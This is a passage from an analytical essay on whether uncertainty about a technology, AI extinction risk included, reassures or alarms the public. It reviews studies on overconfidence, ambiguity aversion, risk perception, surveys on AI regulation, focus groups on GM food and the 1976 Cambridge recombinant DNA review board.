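The second study therefore assigned the task at random. The researchers gave 254 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, eight questions with four possible answers each. Some had no extra task. Others had to write down two pieces of missing information that would help them choose. If the question was which of four cars had the largest engine, for example, they could write that they did not know what a Mazda CX-5 was. A third group used an older technique, writing down two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right.

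| | No extra task | Listed two unknowns | Argued for another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 61.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% |
| Answers correct | 37.6% | 41.3% | 44.2% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 23.5 | 15.5 | 17.2 |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence by about a third. Arguing for another answer helped mostly by leading some people to switch to the right one.

A method that made everyone less confident would harm people who were already too cautious, so the third study looked for this side effect. It used 250 adults from an online panel and questions drawn at random from a very large set. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. On topics where people had been overconfident, such as atomic weights and the calories in food, it fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. On topics where they had been accurate or too cautious, such as the populations of American states,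 it hardly changed. The difference in effect between the two sets of topics fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.063), so the claim that the method corrects only misplaced confidence is still tentative.

These studies are good evidence that people pay too little attention to what they do not know, but weaker evidence that this makes them calm. Walters and colleagues expect someone who considers the unknowns to move towards even odds (50% when there are two possible answers). If the same thing happened with AI, a person who put the chance of extinction at 2% would raise it, and one who put it at 98% would lower it.

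The method can also only remind people of what they already know, which matters a great deal for unknown unknowns. Walters and colleagues give the example of an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she knows that a bomb requires enriched uranium but has forgotten to ask whether Iraq has any, a prompt may remind her, so they call this a retrievable unknown. The same prompt wouldn't help a novice who has never heard of enrichment unless someone taught him about it first. With advanced AI, laypeople are often in the novice's position, and so are experts when it comes to dangers that nobody has thought of.

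### Reading a range to suit oneself

People often have a stake in the answer, so inattention is only part of the explanation. A vague number makes it easier for them to believe what they prefer. For example, if a forecaster predicts "between 1 and 5 degrees" of warming, people know the limits but not whether values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an early experiment by the psychologist Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues on how people interpret a range when they are told nothing else about it. Participants chose among three possible distributions of the values. About as many thought every value was equally likely as thought the middle values were most likely, and a small minority thought the extremes were most likely.

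*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017) reports two later studies in which the choice also depended on people's motives and general outlook. The studies were about climate change and American gun laws, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, and many participants would already have had opinions on these subjects. A reader who opposes emission cuts could, for instance, take "1 to 5 degrees" to mean probably 1 or 2, while a reader who wants them could take it to mean probably 4 or 5, and both readings fit the stated range. Differences in numerical skill and reasoning ability did not account for the effect. Showing people the correct distribution on a graph weakened it, and in one case removed it.

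This remedy is hard to apply to AI, because published figures for p(doom) cover almost the whole scale and nobody knows which distribution the graph should show. Readers who want to stop worrying can settle on the figures near zero, while those who distrust technology companies can settle on higher ones. Neither group has to reject the experts, since almost every figure has some expert who supports it. That would explain why a vague range reassures people who want reassurance, but not why it would reassure the public as a whole.

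People with less at stake do not necessarily lean towards the comforting end either. In a study by Johnson and Slovic, described by van der Bles and colleagues, Americans read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in one person in a million, but that the risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. About half took the highest figure to be the correct one.

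Some industries have nevertheless relied on doubt to keep customers and legislators calm. After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for research and publicity that stressed what remained unproven. A 1969 memo from one of them, Brown & Williamson, called doubt the company's product. The companies did not have to show that cigarettes were safe, because smokers could keep smoking and legislators could put off new rules as long as the question seemed open. Opponents of cuts in carbon emissions have used uncertainty about the climate in much the same way.

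These campaigns are evidence of what the companies thought would work. They are less useful for measuring how much effect the doubt had, because smokers were addicted and the industry also lobbied politicians directly. Smokers also had an unusually strong motive to believe that the danger was unproven. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work may have a mild version of that motive, but someone who expects a chatbot to take their job has the opposite motive.

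### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes another survey, in which 1,101 American adults had to explain their answers. Researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and an explanation could fall under more than one.

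| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of the people in the first row said that nuclear war, pandemics or climate change should come first, not that the danger from AI was unproven. The wording of the statement encouraged this comparison. One respondent thought the risks of AI were worth considering, but "not to that extent". A person can fully believe a warning about AI and still think other risks should come first. Younger respondents gave this answer more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), perhaps because many of them were thinking of climate change, although Rethink Priorities treats the age difference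 as exploratory.

The people who thought that AI was not yet a threat come closer to discounting what is unproven. Many seemed to think that if AI could not cause extinction now, nobody needed to worry about it now, and Rethink Priorities remarks on how often they saw no need to give any further argument. One had written a paper about the dangers of AI in 1984 and pointed out that humanity was still here 39 years later. Another could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. This is a natural way to reason from experience, and it resembles what Kates heard on the flood plains. But some of these people may have had other reasons they didn't give, such as a belief that there would be time to act once the danger was visible. Their answers also reflect the AI systems of 2023, and people who were unworried because a voice assistant made mistakes may change their minds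 when it becomes reliable.

Respondents who expected people to stay in control were reassured by something they thought they knew, for example that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. They may well have been wrong about this, but a communicator would have to correct a mistaken belief about how AI works differently from a tendency to take comfort in uncertainty.

None of the themes is "nobody knows what will happen, so I am not worried". Ignorance came up mostly among people who answered "don't know" or neither agreed nor disagreed, who typically wrote that they were unsure or did not know much about the subject. Rethink Priorities did not sort these answers formally, so this is only an impression. People who are unsure of their own knowledge may also react differently when they hear that experts are unsure too. Still, these people seem to have withheld judgment on the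 statement, and more of them might have rejected it if uncertainty were reassuring in itself.

Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons, and may come up with an explanation only when asked. A respondent who ranks climate change above AI might have dismissed the danger from AI first and thought of the ranking afterwards. The sample was not weighted to match the American population, so the percentages describe only these 342 people.

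### Overlooking a gap and hearing a warning

The main objection to the reassurance account is that most of this evidence concerns people who overlook a danger, while the account is about people who hear of one and relax. A student who gives 14% to "All Other Problems" has probably not thought about what else could stop a car, rather than taken comfort from the idea that nobody knows. A campaigner who warns that AI may fail in unforeseen ways draws attention to the kind of possibility the student missed.

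The car experiment partly answers this view. The students read in their instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", and that this was why the tree had a catch-all. They neglected the catch-all anyway, so a passing remark that a list is incomplete may have little effect. But participants in the studies by Walters and colleagues became less confident when they had to write down two particular things they did not know.

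A warning about unknown unknowns falls somewhere between these. However forceful it is, it gives listeners nothing specific to write down. They may accept that there could be dangers nobody has thought of, fail to picture any, and carry on as before. This is probably the most defensible version of the reassurance account, because it requires only that an abstract danger make less of an impression than a concrete one, not that anyone find ignorance comforting.

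An episode from the 1970s suggests that people who are told about an uncertainty may instead imagine the worst. Scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility of contamination by the new organisms they created. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, people at first praised the scientists for their sense of responsibility. Then speculation spread, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and the scientists came under attack. Slovic and colleagues conclude that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence. This is a single case, however, and nobody involved measured how public opinion changed.

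An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving three groups the same list of known harms from AI. The first would see only the list, and the second would see it with an entry for "other harms". The third would also read that experts expect some harms they cannot yet name. If the third group were less worried than the first, the experts' uncertainty would be reassuring people. If the second group were as worried as the first and the third were more worried, people would be overlooking unlisted dangers only until someone warned them.

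## The view that people hear uncertainty as a warning

People may become frightened when a speaker draws attention to what nobody knows. On this second account, they hear "nobody can tell what this will do" as bad news in itself, as they would from a surgeon before an operation. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, an article in the journalism magazine Nieman Reports, lists uncertainty among the things that make people more afraid of a risk. It describes uncertainty as not having enough answers, and says this explains the widespread fear of new technologies.

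It is plausible that people hear uncertainty as a warning, but new technologies are rarely just uncertain. They may also be powerful, hard to avoid and controlled by strangers, and people could fear them for any of those reasons. Evidence for this view would have to show that ignorance itself causes some of the fear.

### Dread and the unknown

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from economic data how safe a technology has to be before people accept it. He assumed that society had found by trial and error roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. This assumption doesn't help with a technology nobody has tried yet, and it depends on people being content with the risks they live with.

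In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought the current risks were too high, and their ratings of an activity's risk had little systematic relationship to their ratings of its benefit.

The participants also rated each activity on nine characteristics:

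- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon it does its harm
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- how far personal skill can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people have learned to live with it or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For instance, an activity that seemed new usually seemed poorly understood. Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical technique for summarising such overlaps, to reduce the nine characteristics to two dimensions. One ran from familiar, voluntary activities to new, involuntary ones with delayed effects, and the other reflected how likely a mishap was to be fatal.

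Larger studies followed, and in *Perception of risk* (1987) Slovic mapped 81 hazards using 18 characteristics. He called the map's two main dimensions "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the danger. It scores high on unknown risk if it seems invisible, new, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science.

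| | Low dread | High dread |
|---|---|---|
| **High on the unknown** | Microwave ovens, fluoridated water | Gene technology, radioactive waste |
| **Low on the unknown** | Bicycles, power mowers | Handguns, dynamite |

If ignorance were the main source of alarm, people would most want strict rules for the hazards in the top row. Slovic found that dread was the better predictor. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more they wanted strict regulation, while the unknown dimension was a much weaker guide. (There are exceptions on the ground, since fluoridated water has had determined opponents for decades.)

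This is evidence against a simple version of the alarm account, but it is weaker than it first appears because the unknown dimension covers more than scientific ignorance. Scientists understand asbestos well, but it can still score high because its fibres are invisible and its diseases take decades to appear. A weak result for the whole dimension might therefore hide a stronger one for scientific ignorance. Ignorance may also cause some of the dread, because it is hard to feel in control of something that nobody understands.

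Slovic also thought that the unknown matters a great deal after an accident. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths but did enormous damage to the nuclear industry. A train crash that kills many people may cause much less disturbance beyond the families involved, because people think they know how trains fail. An accident in a poorly understood system suggests that more will follow. If Slovic is right, people could live calmly with an unpredictable technology for years and then change their minds after one fairly small accident.

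### Ninety balls

Hazard ratings can't show whether people dislike ignorance itself, because the hazards differ in so many other ways. Ellsberg's bets are a much better test, since people don't have strong feelings about coloured balls. Even so, people could prefer the counted urn for another reason, such as a suspicion that someone has filled the uncounted one with the wrong colour. Another problem in Ellsberg's paper makes such explanations less plausible.

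An urn holds 90 balls. Exactly 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player can win $100 on any of these bets:

| Bet | The player wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 33% |
| B | black | somewhere from 0% to 67% |
| C | red or yellow | somewhere from 33% to 100% |
| D | black or yellow | 67% |

Offered A or B, people often choose A. Offered C or D, they often choose D. Each choice is reasonable taken alone, but no set of probabilities can justify both. Choosing A over B implies that

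P(red) > P(black)

and choosing D over C implies that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Yellow appears on both sides of the second line and cancels out, leaving P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first line. Someone who suspected a trick and thought black balls were scarce would choose A, but to be consistent would also have to choose C. People who choose A and D are avoiding the bets with unknown odds. Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people wanted to keep their choices even after considering the contradiction.

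He suggested that such people combine their best estimate with the worst case:

value of a bet = c × (best estimate) + (1 − c) × (worst case)

Here c is the person's confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. Suppose c is one half and the best estimate is 33% each for black and yellow. Bet A is then worth 33, because its odds are known. Bet B is worth ½ × 33 + ½ × 0, or about 17. Bet C is worth ½ × 67 + ½ × 33, or 50, and bet D is worth 67. The rule therefore produces the common choices, A and D.

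Applied to a danger, the rule makes uncertainty look like a higher risk. An adviser who puts the chance of extinction at exactly 10% and one who is torn evenly between 0% and 20% imply the same expected loss. A person who followed Ellsberg's rule with c at one half would treat the second adviser's danger as if it were

½ × 10% + ½ × 20% = 15%

The strongest case for the alarm account is a person who has heard nothing that raises the average estimate of the danger and dislikes AI no more than before, but acts as though the danger had gone up by half.

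But the rule needs a worst case, and unknown unknowns do not have a defined one. A listener could assume that the worst case is certain disaster, which would raise the 10% in this example to 55%. The same assumption, though, would make almost any new technology look intolerable, including a new vaccine. A listener could instead consider only the dangers that someone has described, and then the unknown ones would add nothing. People's choices about the urn show that they dislike vague odds on outcomes they can name, but do not show how they react when nobody can name the outcomes.

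### Small chances of a large loss

Ellsberg's bets offered prizes, with odds that were usually moderate. Later experimenters changed both features, and found that people do not avoid ambiguity everywhere. The general pattern, which individual experiments reproduce unevenly, looks like this:

| | Unlikely | Fairly or very likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain** | People often prefer vague odds | People usually avoid vague odds |
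| **Loss** | People usually avoid vague odds | People often prefer vague odds |

Simple arithmetic helps explain the pattern. If the chance of a loss is put at about 1%, the true chance can't be more than one percentage point lower, but it could be 5% or 10%, so a vague estimate mostly leaves room for worse odds. If the chance is put at about 95%, it can hardly be worse but could be much better. The reverse applies to gains, so someone buying a lottery ticket may like not knowing the exact odds.

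An AI catastrophe belongs in the bottom row, and most people who consider it unlikely would be in the left-hand cell. Based on the experiments, vague odds should therefore alarm them. Viscusi also notes in *Smoking status and public responses to ambiguous scientific risk evidence* that researchers have found a result similar to Ellsberg's for small probabilities of a loss.

Small probabilities also tend to be vague. Viscusi, Huber and Bell explain in *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* that estimating a low probability precisely takes a large sample, which is a particular problem for new risks. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses. Testers who tried it 1,000 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous failure (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). If they saw none, they could not tell this system from one that never fails, or from one that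 fails once in 5,000 uses. New technologies will therefore often trouble people who dislike vague odds of rare disasters.

The pattern predicts a different reaction from people who already think catastrophe is likely. Someone whose p(doom) is 90% is in the right-hand cell, and could take comfort from hearing that nobody really knows. The same sentence could alarm an optimist, so a pollster who averaged their answers might find no effect. Vagueness can also make a remote benefit more attractive. Someone thrilled by a small, unspecified chance that AI will cure most diseases could welcome the uncertainty.

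These predictions go somewhat beyond the evidence, because participants in such experiments usually play for modest sums or only imagine losing money, whereas extinction is irreversible. Very frightening outcomes may also change how people use probabilities. In what researchers call probability neglect, people focus on the bad outcome and largely ignore its likelihood, so they may pay almost as much to remove a small chance of it as a chance many times larger. They would then have no reason to care whether the odds were exact or vague. That would fit Slovic's finding that dread predicts demands for regulation better than the unknown does, and it would mean that ambiguity matters most for dangers that worry people only moderately.

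### When experts disagree

People are more likely to learn of uncertainty about a public danger through experts contradicting each other, or one expert giving an enormous range, than through an urn with an unknown mix of balls. Viscusi mentions a prominent British scientist who said that the human form of mad cow disease would kill between 500 and 500,000 people. A reader could take the midpoint, about 250,000, but one who thinks in multiples would pick about 16,000, which is as many times larger than 500 as it is smaller than 500,000. Readers can therefore disagree about the middle by a factor of about sixteen without being biased.

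In a simpler case, Viscusi asked adults to imagine that they had to move to one of two areas with cancer-causing air pollution. In the first area, two groups of scientists had estimated the risk differently. Both groups worked for the government, both worked for the polluting industry, or one worked for each. In the second area, everyone knew the exact risk. A computer program kept adjusting the second area's risk until the person thought the two areas were equally dangerous.

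The method turns a vague danger into a single number. Let S be the risk that a person sees in the uncertain area and R the exact risk in the other one. If U is how good life is in health and V is how good it is with cancer, a person who finds the areas equally attractive satisfies

(1 − S)U + SV = (1 − R)U + RV

This gives R = S for any U and V, as long as health is better than cancer. Viscusi therefore did not need to know how much each person feared the disease.

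Suppose that two studies put the risk at 100 and 200 cases per million. (These figures are invented.) Someone who gives the studies equal weight should treat the area like one with a known risk of 150. If that person instead chooses 180, the higher study has a weight of w, where

w × 200 + (1 − w) × 100 = 180

and w = 0.8, or four times the weight of the lower study.

Respondents took both estimates into account but tended to give the higher one more weight, particularly when the studies conflicted. Some of this could be sensible. A company has a motive to play down its own pollution, so a low figure from its scientists deserves some suspicion. But the credibility of the source did not explain the whole effect, and respondents knew nothing about the studies' methods or dates that could give them another reason to prefer one. Their preference for the higher estimate fits the study of polluted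 drinking water in which about half the readers took the top of the stated range to be the correct figure.

There is a difficulty in reading these answers as beliefs, because the equation assumes that people care only about the probability of cancer. An Ellsberg-style respondent might think that 150 per million was the best estimate and still dislike the doubt. With a confidence of one half and a worst case of 200, this person would choose

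½ × 150 + ½ × 200 = 175

The answer comes from a dislike of vague odds, though it looks like a belief that the study with the higher estimate is nearly right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to calm or persuade people, because explaining the evidence might correct a mistaken belief but leave the dislike in place until the studies agree.

Conflicting evidence tends to alarm people, but the effect is fairly uneven. In the survey, smokers were less likely to overweight the higher estimate. They had not chosen the pollution it asked about, so they were not defending a habit. The result suggests that people who tolerate one serious danger may also react more calmly to doubts about another.

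This finding may not carry over to AI. Viscusi's respondents compared small risks estimated by anonymous scientists, whereas published figures for p(doom) range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. An audience that gave extra weight to the higher figures would be more worried by hearing both extremes than by hearing everyone agree on the average. But people who hear that AI is nearly certain to kill everyone may decide that the speaker is a crank, and give the estimate no weight.

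### Perceived unpredictability in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the main task, each person rated how predictable AI's consequences are for human society, from 1 (very unpredictable) to 7 (very predictable). They also rated whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk, and whether it required regulation.

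The main task was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

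A proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to win if its purpose was safety instead of innovation, roughly four times the effect of either other feature. This understates safety's advantage when the two purposes competed, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs. Excluding those pairs implies that people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time and the innovation proposal about 39%.

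The average also hides wide differences between countries:

| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 |
| United States | 16.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 |
| Brazil | 9.3 |
| India | 3.0 |
| China | 1.3 |

In India and China, the advantage fell just short of statistical significance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries may care more about technology-driven growth. Whatever the reason, a general human fear of the unknown should show up clearly in the world's two most populous countries.

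Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had rated the consequences of AI as unpredictable with those who had rated them as predictable, leaving out those who chose the midpoint. As they had predicted, the first group favoured safety more strongly. This result fits the alarm account and goes against the idea that people who see AI as unpredictable relax about it.

The comparison is much weaker evidence than the 12-point result. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the features of the proposals, but they only measured how unpredictable people thought AI was. The two groups could differ in education, nationality, experience of AI or general outlook, and any of these could explain their choices. To show that seeing AI as unpredictable makes people cautious, the researchers would have had to change how unpredictable it seemed to some respondents but not others.

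Another of their results fits poorly with the alarm account. Across the whole sample, people who found AI less predictable were very slightly *less* likely to agree that it required regulation (a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). People who saw AI as risky were slightly more likely to agree (0.11). Both relationships are weak, and differences between countries may partly explain them, so they don't show that unpredictability makes people less supportive of regulation.

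The contrast is understandable, because every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation. Respondents had to say what they wanted rules to achieve and could not choose to have none. Someone who thinks that nobody can foresee what AI will do may want whatever rules are made to protect people, but may also doubt that legislators can write sensible rules for something so unpredictable. That person would then favour safety in the experiment and give a lukewarm answer to the general question.

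The survey also focused people on harms that had already been named. Before the comparisons, respondents read about lost jobs, biased policing, invasions of privacy and arms races, along with the benefits of AI in each area. Respondents who chose "safety against AI harms" may have had those particular harms in mind. The question about predictability covers unknown unknowns, but it also covers uncertainty about known harms, such as how many jobs will be lost.

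### Doubt or dislike

People who already dislike a technology have a reason to call it unpredictable, because "nobody knows what this will do" sounds more reasonable than "I don't want it" and is hard to refute. If this is common, the link between unpredictability and caution is reversed, because the dislike comes first and people then express it as worry about the unknown.

Slovic and his colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays twenty-second, while a group of experts ranked nuclear power twentieth and X-rays seventh. Both technologies expose people to ionising radiation, which is invisible and slow to cause cancer whether it comes from a reactor or an X-ray machine, so fear of a poorly understood ray would not explain why the members ranked them so differently. They seem to have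 reacted more to what they associated with each technology, which was medical care for X-rays and bombs and accidents for nuclear power.

Some of the other evidence counts against the objection. People avoid bets with unknown odds even when the bet is on an urn, which gives them nothing to dislike. We would also expect dislike to make a technology look both dangerous and useless, yet Fischhoff and colleagues found little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. That second point is weaker than it looks, because they compared activities rather than individual people. Average ratings of risk and benefit may be unrelated across 30 activities even if people who hate nuclear power see only danger in it and people who love it see only cheap electricity.

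In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, perceived unpredictability and perceived risk had a correlation of only 0.21, so each statistically accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must therefore have thought AI unpredictable without thinking it especially risky, or the reverse. If people simply meant "bad" when they called AI "unpredictable", the two answers should have gone together much more often.

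Unpredictability was slightly more closely linked to distrust. People who found AI less predictable also tended to have less confidence in technology companies (a correlation of −0.27) and in their government (−0.25). They may distrust these institutions because nobody seems able to say where AI is going. They may also find AI unpredictable because they don't trust the people in charge of it to behave predictably, which they could think without considering the technology itself.

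## The view that trust and control matter more

On the third account, people who hear that nobody knows what a technology will do think mainly about who is in charge of it. They consider whether those in charge have dealt honestly with earlier surprises, and whether anyone could stop them if something went wrong. The same person might accept one unpredictable technology and oppose another because different organisations run them.

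The fullest evidence for this view concerns gene technology. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports on group discussions of genetically modified (GM) crops and food. The European Commission funded the project, known as PABE, which ran while Europeans were arguing bitterly over the first shipments of GM soya and maize from the United States.

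### Fifty-five groups in five countries

Between September 1998 and the autumn of 1999, research teams in the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Spain each recruited 11 groups of ordinary citizens. In total, 432 people took part in 140 hours of discussion. The teams looked for people of different ages, levels of education, religious practice and shopping habits, and one group in each country had scientific training. They tried to exclude farmers, biologists and anyone who worked in biotechnology.

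People in a focus group talk to each other and can raise their own concerns, whereas poll respondents choose among prepared answers. The moderators of the early groups spent the first half-hour on changes in food and farming without mentioning GM. They then introduced the term with a short definition and examples, such as maize with a bacterial gene that makes it kill insect pests. In the last half-hour, participants read statements from an imaginary regulator, company and environmental group.

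The researchers found nearly the same arguments in every country, though they had expected differences because the dispute was much fiercer in some than in others.

### Questions about the people in charge

Participants generally knew little about genetics and readily admitted it. Some thought that tasteless supermarket tomatoes were already genetically modified. Their main concerns did not depend on such mistakes, however. Marris and colleagues list 12 questions that they kept asking, including:

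- Why do we need these products, and who will benefit?
- Who decided to develop them?
- Why did nobody tell us before they reached the shops?
- Do regulators have enough power to stand up to large companies?
- How have decision-makers allowed for what nobody can know?
- What will they do about unforeseen harm, and who will be responsible for it?

Almost none of these questions are about genes. Most participants saw both good and bad in GM crops, and they tended to become more hostile as the discussion went on. Marris and colleagues attribute the growing hostility to the lack of satisfactory answers. It could also be an effect of the method, because group discussion can strengthen people's opinions.

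The last two questions concern unknown unknowns. Participants assumed that nobody could know all the long-term effects of GM crops. They expected some unintended effects, both harmful and beneficial, including some that nobody had imagined. These views are close to the premises of the two-way argument, but participants drew them from experience and did not regard this uncertainty as a failure of science.

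Much of that experience involved mistakes by officials. Participants talked about asbestos, pesticides and above all BSE, or mad cow disease. They had concluded from these cases that officials cannot foresee every harm, call a product safe anyway, and act only when a scandal forces them to. They also thought that people often ignore safety rules, which many had seen happen at work. Officials and company representatives told the researchers that BSE had destroyed the public's trust in regulators. Participants did not think the public had trusted regulators much before BSE, which they described as typical of how institutions behave.

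It is unclear to what extent participants would have raised unknown unknowns without prompting. The environmental group's statement in the early sessions mentioned unpredictable long-term effects, and the later groups spent half an hour on the subject because the researchers had already identified it as an important theme. The researchers had also asked in their original proposal whether experiences such as BSE shaped people's views, so they were already listening for that answer. But participants chose which past failures to mention, and their choices differed by region. In France, for instance, they mentioned water pollution from pig farms in Brittany.

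Participants' reasoning partly avoids the dispute between Cowen and Alexander over which past cases to compare with a new technology. They looked instead at the record of the institutions, which is much longer than that of any new product. Someone who cannot list the possible effects of GM maize can still ask how officials behaved the last time a product had effects nobody had foreseen.

This record is also biased, because people remember BSE as a disaster but few can name a food additive that officials correctly called safe. A fair estimate of how often regulators fail would have to count their correct judgments as well as their mistakes. Participants had better grounds for saying that officials deny uncertainty, since they could see those denials in the officials' own statements.

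### Uncertainty and need

Many of the policymakers and GM supporters the researchers interviewed believed that the public demands zero risk. They objected that such a demand would have prevented the steam engine, electricity and the car. This objection resembles Cowen's argument from the printing press.

Marris and colleagues reject this description of the public. Participants knew that everyday life is full of risks, which people have to balance against benefits. They thought the uncertainty about GM crops was irreducible and did not ask scientists to remove it. They wanted officials to admit the uncertainty and explain how they had allowed for it.

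The imaginary regulator said there was no scientific evidence that the insect toxin in the maize could harm humans. Participants regularly objected that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety. Alexander made the same point about the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, so at least some laypeople recognise this form of the safe uncertainty fallacy when an official commits it.

Because participants expected surprises, they wanted a good reason for going ahead. Marris and colleagues describe them as weighing uncertainty against need, whereas an official assessment weighs risk against benefit. One participant asked about the urgency of "this life-scale experiment". For people who reason this way, ignorance is a reason to ask more of those who promote a technology. It does not reassure them, but it does not lead them to reject the technology outright either.

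Participants were more willing to accept GM medicines, although they knew that medicines have unforeseen effects too. They drew roughly these contrasts:

| | Medicines | GM food |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Treats an illness | Unclear |
| Who bears the risk | The patient, who also benefits | Everyone who eats the food |
| Information | A doctor explains the possible side effects | Officials call it safe, and many products have no label |
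| Choice | The patient can refuse | Hard to avoid |
| After it goes on sale | Monitoring, and a chance of recall | No large-scale monitoring |

The comparison supports the trust account, because the technique is the same and most of the differences concern honesty and control. The comparison also fits the earlier calculation in which trying a technology immediately was worthwhile only if people could withdraw it. Participants wanted labels on GM food partly so that somebody could trace a harmful product and remove it from sale.

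But their picture of medicine was rather idealised, and few of them knew that GM medicines such as insulin were already on the market. The first row of the table is also a serious alternative explanation. *Biotechnology and the European public* describes a sample survey from November 1999, during the last months of the PABE project. Europeans widely opposed GM food and supported medical uses, and they were generally unwilling to accept the risks where they saw moral difficulties or no real benefit. People who wanted medicine more than pest-resistant maize would have given the same answers, whatever they thought of regulators.

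### A citizens' review in Cambridge

Unlike focus groups, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to make a decision during the scare over recombinant DNA, which Slovic and colleagues cite as an example of people imagining the worst.

In 1976 Harvard University was planning a special laboratory for this research. Opponents feared that an altered organism might escape and spread disease, and there was no record of such accidents to calculate the odds from. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the Cambridge city council held two crowded hearings and voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, required these experiments to be done in P3 or P4 laboratories, the two strictest of its four types. The council also set up a review board of residents. According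 to a City of Cambridge document, the board's main task was to decide whether research in P3 laboratories might harm public health in the city.

Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports that there were seven members, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician. None of them had experience of biological research. The city's list has nine names, including a structural engineer and a former mayor. The members were laypeople in gene technology, but they were not a random sample of Cambridge residents.

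The board worked like a jury and heard both sides. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, it listened to at least 35 people for 75 hours and deliberated for another 25. It therefore spent 100 hours on one question, whereas each PABE group had two or four. The members unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH. In February 1977 the council unanimously turned almost all their recommendations into law, with the vote of Alfred Vellucci, the research's most outspoken opponent on the council.

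Dalton reports two of the main conditions in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Scientists could not do experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory and EK-2, a level of biological containment that depends on the bacteria hosting the new DNA, and a new five-member city committee would oversee all the research. The Cambridge City Council ordinance required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. According to the National Library of Medicine, it also went beyond the NIH rules by requiring safety training for workers and seats for laboratory technicians on each institution's own biohazard committee.

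These conditions addressed several of the questions that the PABE participants would ask two decades later. Someone outside the universities would watch the research, and the people most exposed to an accident would have a say. The board ruled out the most dangerous work and put the rest under local control, and it did not need an agreed probability of disaster to do so.

The case also shows that laypeople do not always stay alarmed about a speculative danger. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board's work impressed both George Wald and Matthew Meselson, biologists who disagreed about the research.

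The members may instead have approved the research because they decided the danger was small, and added the conditions as a precaution. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research argued more skilfully and had the existing data on their side. The members heard the evidence and drew up the controls in the same months, so nobody can tell which influenced them more. They never had to decide whether to permit the research without local oversight, but they might have refused.

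### How values affect who counts as an expert

Trust can depend on whether people like what a speaker has to say, as well as on how institutions behaved in the past. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested a theory that people tend to form beliefs about risk that suit their values. They wanted to explain why Americans persistently disagree about facts on which most scientists agree.

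The theory sorts people by how they think society should work. Those with hierarchical and individualistic values respect authority and commerce and tend to doubt claims that industry is dangerous. Those with egalitarian and communitarian values resent inequality and accept such claims more easily.

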